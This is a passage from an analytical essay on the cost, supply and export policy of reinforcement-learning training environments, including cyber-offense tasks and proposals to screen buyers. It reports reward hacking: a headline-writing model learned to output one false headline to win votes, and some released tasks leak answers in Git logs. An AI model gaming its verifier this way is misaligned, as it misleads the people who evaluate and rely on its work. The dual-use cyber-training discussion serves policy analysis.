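| AI writes the tasks at $10 each | $46,000 to $356,000 | $18,000 | 3 to 20 |
| Exclusive tasks at 4 to 5 times the price | $994,000 to $12.3 million | $18,000 | 55 to 683 |

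Twenty runs is not excessive, since OpenPipe needed 15 to tune a much simpler agent. Reuse works well for testing settings or training a new starting model, but not for further training of a model that already passes most of the tasks. The paint maker saves much less through reuse because each run needs 3,200 new experiments. Even at $20 each, the experiments cost about 18 times as much as the computing power, however many runs share the equipment.

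If AI writes the tasks, the replica and the checking become the largest costs. Foody argues that models can't replace experts here, because a model that writes scoring criteria for its own mistakes might get half the criteria wrong. Foody's company sells experts' work, but the argument is reasonable for a company trying to improve the best model available. Foody makes exceptions for some coding tasks and for training a weaker model on tasks written by a stronger one. The second exception would cover many firms with a small open-weight model.

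Exclusivity adds to the cost only if a firm buys its tasks, because tasks written by its own staff are already exclusive to it.

### What money buys slowly

A firm can rent more chips within days, but getting more of its own experts' time is much harder. At ten hours each, 1,000 tasks take 10,000 hours. If the property company has five managers who know its rules and each can spare one day a week, they will need almost five years. Outside experts are available in large numbers, and Foody says those at Mercor supplied 2.5 million hours in a single quarter. They know how property managers usually work, but someone still has to teach them how this company works.

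The company could start with fewer tasks. Foody, Vidgen and Robinson (2026, *Expert data drives model performance*) nearly doubled GLM 4.6's score on APEX-Agents by training it on 874 tasks. The score rose almost in a straight line during training, and they expect more tasks to bring further gains. Since the model saw each task only once, more tasks also meant more computation, so the trend doesn't show which of the two raised the score.

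Private data also takes time to obtain. OpenPipe could use real emails only because of a fraud investigation. Gizmodo reports that failed startups now sell their old emails and Slack messages for training, sometimes for $100,000 or more. These archives need cleaning before buyers can use them. SimpleClosure, which helps companies shut down, does the sensitive work of removing all personally identifiable information, according to a Forbes report quoted in beSpacific's *AI's New Training Data*. Another company's archive also wouldn't contain the property company's leases or repair rules. The property company could use its own records, but it would have to protect its tenants' details.

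Verifiers take longest to build for work without a clear right answer. Corbitt describes a project that trained a model to write headlines for Hacker News, a website where readers vote on articles. The verifier was another model that predicted votes. The headlines seemed to improve for about 1,000 updates, but then the headline model began giving every article the same false headline about mass layoffs at Google. The team had to add a second verifier to check each headline against its article.

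Legal work needs much more detailed scoring. Applied Compute, which trains models for other companies, describes a set of over 1,250 legal tasks with more than 75,000 yes-or-no criteria, or about 60 per task. If a lawyer spent five minutes writing each criterion, the full set would take 6,250 hours and cost about $940,000 at $150 an hour.

Small judging errors also add up over so many criteria. The judge model for APEX-Agents wrongly rejected about 1.9% of the criteria that an answer had met. If its errors were independent, a perfect answer would pass all four criteria of a typical APEX-Agents task 93% of the time, but all 60 criteria of a legal task only 32% of the time. Giving credit for each criterion separately, as Mehta and colleagues did, avoids rejecting good attempts. But a model can earn most of the reward for a contract that omits the one clause the client needed, unless a lawyer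 has decided how much that clause should count.

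## Who can obtain environments for sensitive domains

The difficulty of getting an environment matters to governments as well as firms. Some proposals for regulating AI would let developers release models that work as tools, for example by answering questions, while restricting agents that act on their own over many steps. Open-weight models make this distinction hard to maintain, because anyone can train them further after release.

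Suppose a developer tests a new open-weight model on a simulated company network. The model can explain how attacks work but can't complete one, so the developer treats it as a tool and publishes the weights. If the model failed only because it had never practised on a network, anyone who later gets suitable practice networks can train it into an agent, and the developer can't take the weights back.

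Building an environment may not delay a group for long. Setting up CTF-Dojo's old security puzzles by hand would have taken one person about four months, AISI's hardest test network took five months to build, and one laboratory project needed more than a year to get a mobile robot working. These are delays of months or a year or so, while published weights stay available indefinitely. A group would still have to pay for the training and start from a model that sometimes succeeds at the task.

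A developer could allow for this before release by training a copy of the model in the best environments that outsiders could plausibly build, and testing that copy. This would cost more than testing the model without the extra training, but it would better show what others could do with the weights. The test would still miss agents that need no further training, such as the robot systems that learned to pour liquids by storing notes and programs.

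### What the public collections cover

Prime Intellect runs the Environments Hub, a website where people share environments. In Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*, Prime Intellect's Will Brown and Johannes Hagemann describe the Hub as a community platform like GitHub. They want to give other firms the training methods that the big AI companies keep to themselves. The Hub's coverage depends on what contributors choose to share.

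Brown also explains that an environment built for testing can be used for training, since both need tasks, a harness and a way to score the result. A public test of whether models can attack a network could therefore help someone train a model to attack one. Any rule against publishing dangerous training environments would also have to address safety tests.

A second collection, OpenEnv's *Environments*, listed 35 environments in July 2026, plus two from the wider community. They cover coding, command-line work, web browsing, games, finance and driving, among other things. None is specifically for cyber operations or laboratory work, although one, Terminal-Bench, includes some security tasks. The supply is larger than the number of entries, because one entry contains 1,000 synthetic environments with 10,000 tasks. The list is also only a selection, and cyber tasks are available elsewhere,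 including in Xiaomi's release.

### Environments for sale

Buyers with money can choose from more environments, including ready-made test networks such as those from SpecterOps. Other environments are unavailable because a customer has paid extra for exclusive rights or an AI company built them for its own use. Outsiders usually can't tell what these private collections contain.

Most public evidence about who buys environments concerns Chinese AI companies, and little of it concerns sensitive fields. EconoTimes summarises a November 2026 investigation by the newsletter ChinaTalk, which linked nine data companies to work for Chinese AI developers. Data ChinaTalk reviewed indicated that Mercor had sold software engineering environments to Alibaba. ChinaTalk warned that environments for cybersecurity or biology could be used for harmful as well as useful purposes, but did not establish that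 any reported sales covered those fields. It also cautioned that coding practice alone does not necessarily give a model cyber skills.

There may be demand for environments for sensitive domains. According to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, Tencent prepared a request for training data on finance, cybersecurity and self-improving AI. This account comes from one newsletter, and preparing a request doesn't mean Tencent bought the data.

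The same newsletter reports that Chinese AI companies provided about 2% of Mercor's revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of the year, so its Chinese sales that quarter were below about $12 million. AfterQuery reportedly gets at least $50 million a year from Chinese customers. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027, partly to win Chinese model developers as clients.

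Private collections can also leak. 硅星人 reports that Mercor lost four terabytes of data in a breach, which led to a class action lawsuit and caused Meta to suspend its work with the company. ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* argues that the breach could weaken America's advantage in specialised training data. The breach shows that a contract can't guarantee exclusivity, whether or not the stolen files included complete environments.

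### How developers have handled sensitive releases

Xiaomi released its roughly 1,000 cyber tasks along with the checks that score them. It calls reproducing known bugs a "foundational offensive-security skill" that underlies exploit development. In describing the release, Xiaomi presents the tasks as a resource for open research and does not discuss misuse.

The tasks alone probably add little risk, because a small team can make similar ones from public records, and reproducing a bug is much easier than exploiting it. But Xiaomi released the tasks with training software and a small model that can already solve some of them, so a group with modest skills can skip several steps that used to require specialists.

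The quality of the release is in dispute. CMLKevin and Sun (2026), in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, write that two-thirds of Xiaomi's released environments had leaks in their Git logs, which record changes to a program's code and can give away the answer. They give no method for the figure and no breakdown by field, and Xiaomi says that it removed later changes from the history of every coding task. If the figure is right, training on the unrepaired tasks would produce a less capable agent than expected. Outsiders can check the environments because Xiaomi published them. CMLKevin and Sun plan to look for similar faults in the environments that Chinese sellers supply to AI companies, but they need those companies' cooperation.

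Shen and colleagues took more care over the subject matter when they released SETA's 4,567 command-line environments. They acknowledge that better command-line agents could help people break into systems or automate exploitation. To reduce this risk, they based their tasks on public questions and answers and other non-sensitive sources. This should keep out most tasks that involve carrying out attacks, but it can't separate useful skills from harmful ones. About 36% of the tasks involve system administration, which an intruder also needs to know once inside a network.

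The network simulator NetForge RL trains attackers as well as defenders. In a statement on responsible use, Jankowski says the simulator contains no working exploit code. Attacks succeed or fail according to a probability, and the vulnerabilities are only labels. The simulated attacker chooses from 20 kinds of action and never types a command, so Jankowski's claim that it gains no real-world offensive ability is believable. The same simplification limits what defenders can learn. Jankowski also forbids users to connect the simulator to working systems, but this would be hard to enforce because anyone can download the code.

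### A proposal to screen buyers

These precautions limit what an environment contains but don't restrict who can get it. In *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, Dagher (2026), a doctoral and law student at Yale, proposes restricting sales to Chinese AI companies and making sellers check their other customers. Dagher writes that "virtually no laws" govern how American data companies deal with Chinese AI developers. The closest existing rule is a Justice Department programme that prohibits or restricts selling Americans' personal data in bulk to China. It excludes data that doesn't relate to an individual, so it would not cover most simulated offices or networks.

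Dagher wants the president to declare a national security emergency over the supply of AI development services to China and other "countries of concern." The Justice Department would then write a rule covering reinforcement learning environments and other custom training data. Companies could not sell these directly to Chinese developers on a government list. Before selling to anyone else, they would have to establish who owned the customer and what the data would train. They would be liable if they ignored obvious warning signs.

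Enforcement might be easier than it sounds, because sellers have only a few large, well-known customers. They also employ tens of thousands of contractors, any of whom could report a violation. Under existing law, whistleblowers can receive 10% to 30% of the penalty in such cases.

The proposal is designed to slow Chinese AI development, not to keep dangerous environments away from criminals. It would stop an American company from selling Alibaba a harmless simulated office, but would let it sell a realistic network for practising attacks to an American buyer who passed the check. It also exempts publicly available environments, partly to avoid conflicting with constitutional free speech protections, so Xiaomi's cyber tasks would remain available to everyone. Neither Dagher's rule nor the existing programme would prevent anyone from publishing a new set of tasks.

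The rule would slow Chinese developers less if they could buy elsewhere. Dagher cites a count in which four American companies hold more than 75% of the market. An American researcher who visited most of the leading Chinese AI companies in spring 2026 found "almost no data industry" comparable to the American one.

Chinese suppliers of environments may be getting stronger. 硅星人 reports that UniPat, a Chinese data company less than a year old, was in talks in September to raise about $300 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion, with Alibaba and Tencent among the reported investors. The investment wouldn't prove that UniPat's products are good, and CMLKevin and Sun call the environments from Chinese sellers unreliable. But a ban on American sales would give those sellers more customers and a stronger reason to improve.

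The Chinese government has considered its own export controls. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* reports that the proposals were still under review and that regulators were collecting comments from industry. If such controls covered environments, they might prevent future releases like Xiaomi's.

AI companies can also set private limits. EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Export Controls and AI-Output Rules Pressure Chinese AI Developers* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have tightened their restrictions on using their models' outputs to train other models. This makes it harder for a developer without environments to distill those companies' agents, but it does not affect distillation from an open-weight teacher such as MiMo.

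### Why chips are easier to control

Governments have gone much further in controlling computing power. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Chinese companies could still legally rent Nvidia chips in other countries in August 2026. A US agency was then studying how they did it. Since 19 November, an American rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the rule as part of a wider clampdown by the government and American AI companies.

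Like Dagher's proposal, the rule restricts a service as well as a product. But computing power is scarce, and few companies supply it. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* reports that American firms accounted for 96% of the world's AI computing capacity in the last quarter of 2025, with 67% from Nvidia alone. Smuggling 1,000 chips into China adds only the computing power of those chips, whereas one leaked copy of an environment can supply every developer in the country.

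Even chip controls may not last in their present form. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, Rhodium Group describes the American government as choosing between bargaining with China over the controls and enforcing them strictly, and expects a policy somewhere in between.

Model weights are files too, and an earlier American rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, restricted their export for models above a certain computing threshold. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that the rule exempted open-weight models. A government can require a company to guard a file that only the company has, but it can do little once thousands of people have downloaded it.

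Chip controls might limit the supply of environments indirectly, because building them takes computing power. Dagher notes that Mercor spends more on AI model tokens than on its employees, and argues that China would have to use scarce chips to replace what it now buys. This may be true of elaborate environments that need expert checking and many trial runs. Computing power matters much less for simple command-line environments, which a model can write for under 50 cents each when it has existing tasks to work from.

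### What restrictions would cost defenders

A security team that wants an agent to find faults in its own software needs much the same practice tasks as an attacker. Researchers need these tasks to measure what new models can do and to find faulty verifiers before their faults spread into many models. If governments stopped their publication, universities and small firms would lose access first. Large AI companies would still have their own collections, and a well-funded attacker could build some tasks in secret.

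The case for restricting an environment is stronger if it is realistic, took a long time to build, and gives practice in something that public tasks don't teach. A complete copy of a hospital's network would fit this description, but another thousand known bugs would not. The builder could share the copy with vetted defenders, or let them use it on the builder's own machines without handing over the files. Anthropic similarly offered Claude Mythos Preview, a dangerous model, only to selected organisations.

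Laboratories are easier to guard because an agent that needs real experimental results has to use physical equipment. A company that runs experiments for customers can check who they are, review their requests and refuse some. Someone who steals the control software still lacks the robots, the staff who maintain them and the materials.

The laboratory's records and simulations are as easy to copy as any other file, and another group could use them to predict the results of similar experiments. If a laboratory screens its customers but protects these files poorly, people who would fail the screening could still obtain much of what it was meant to control.
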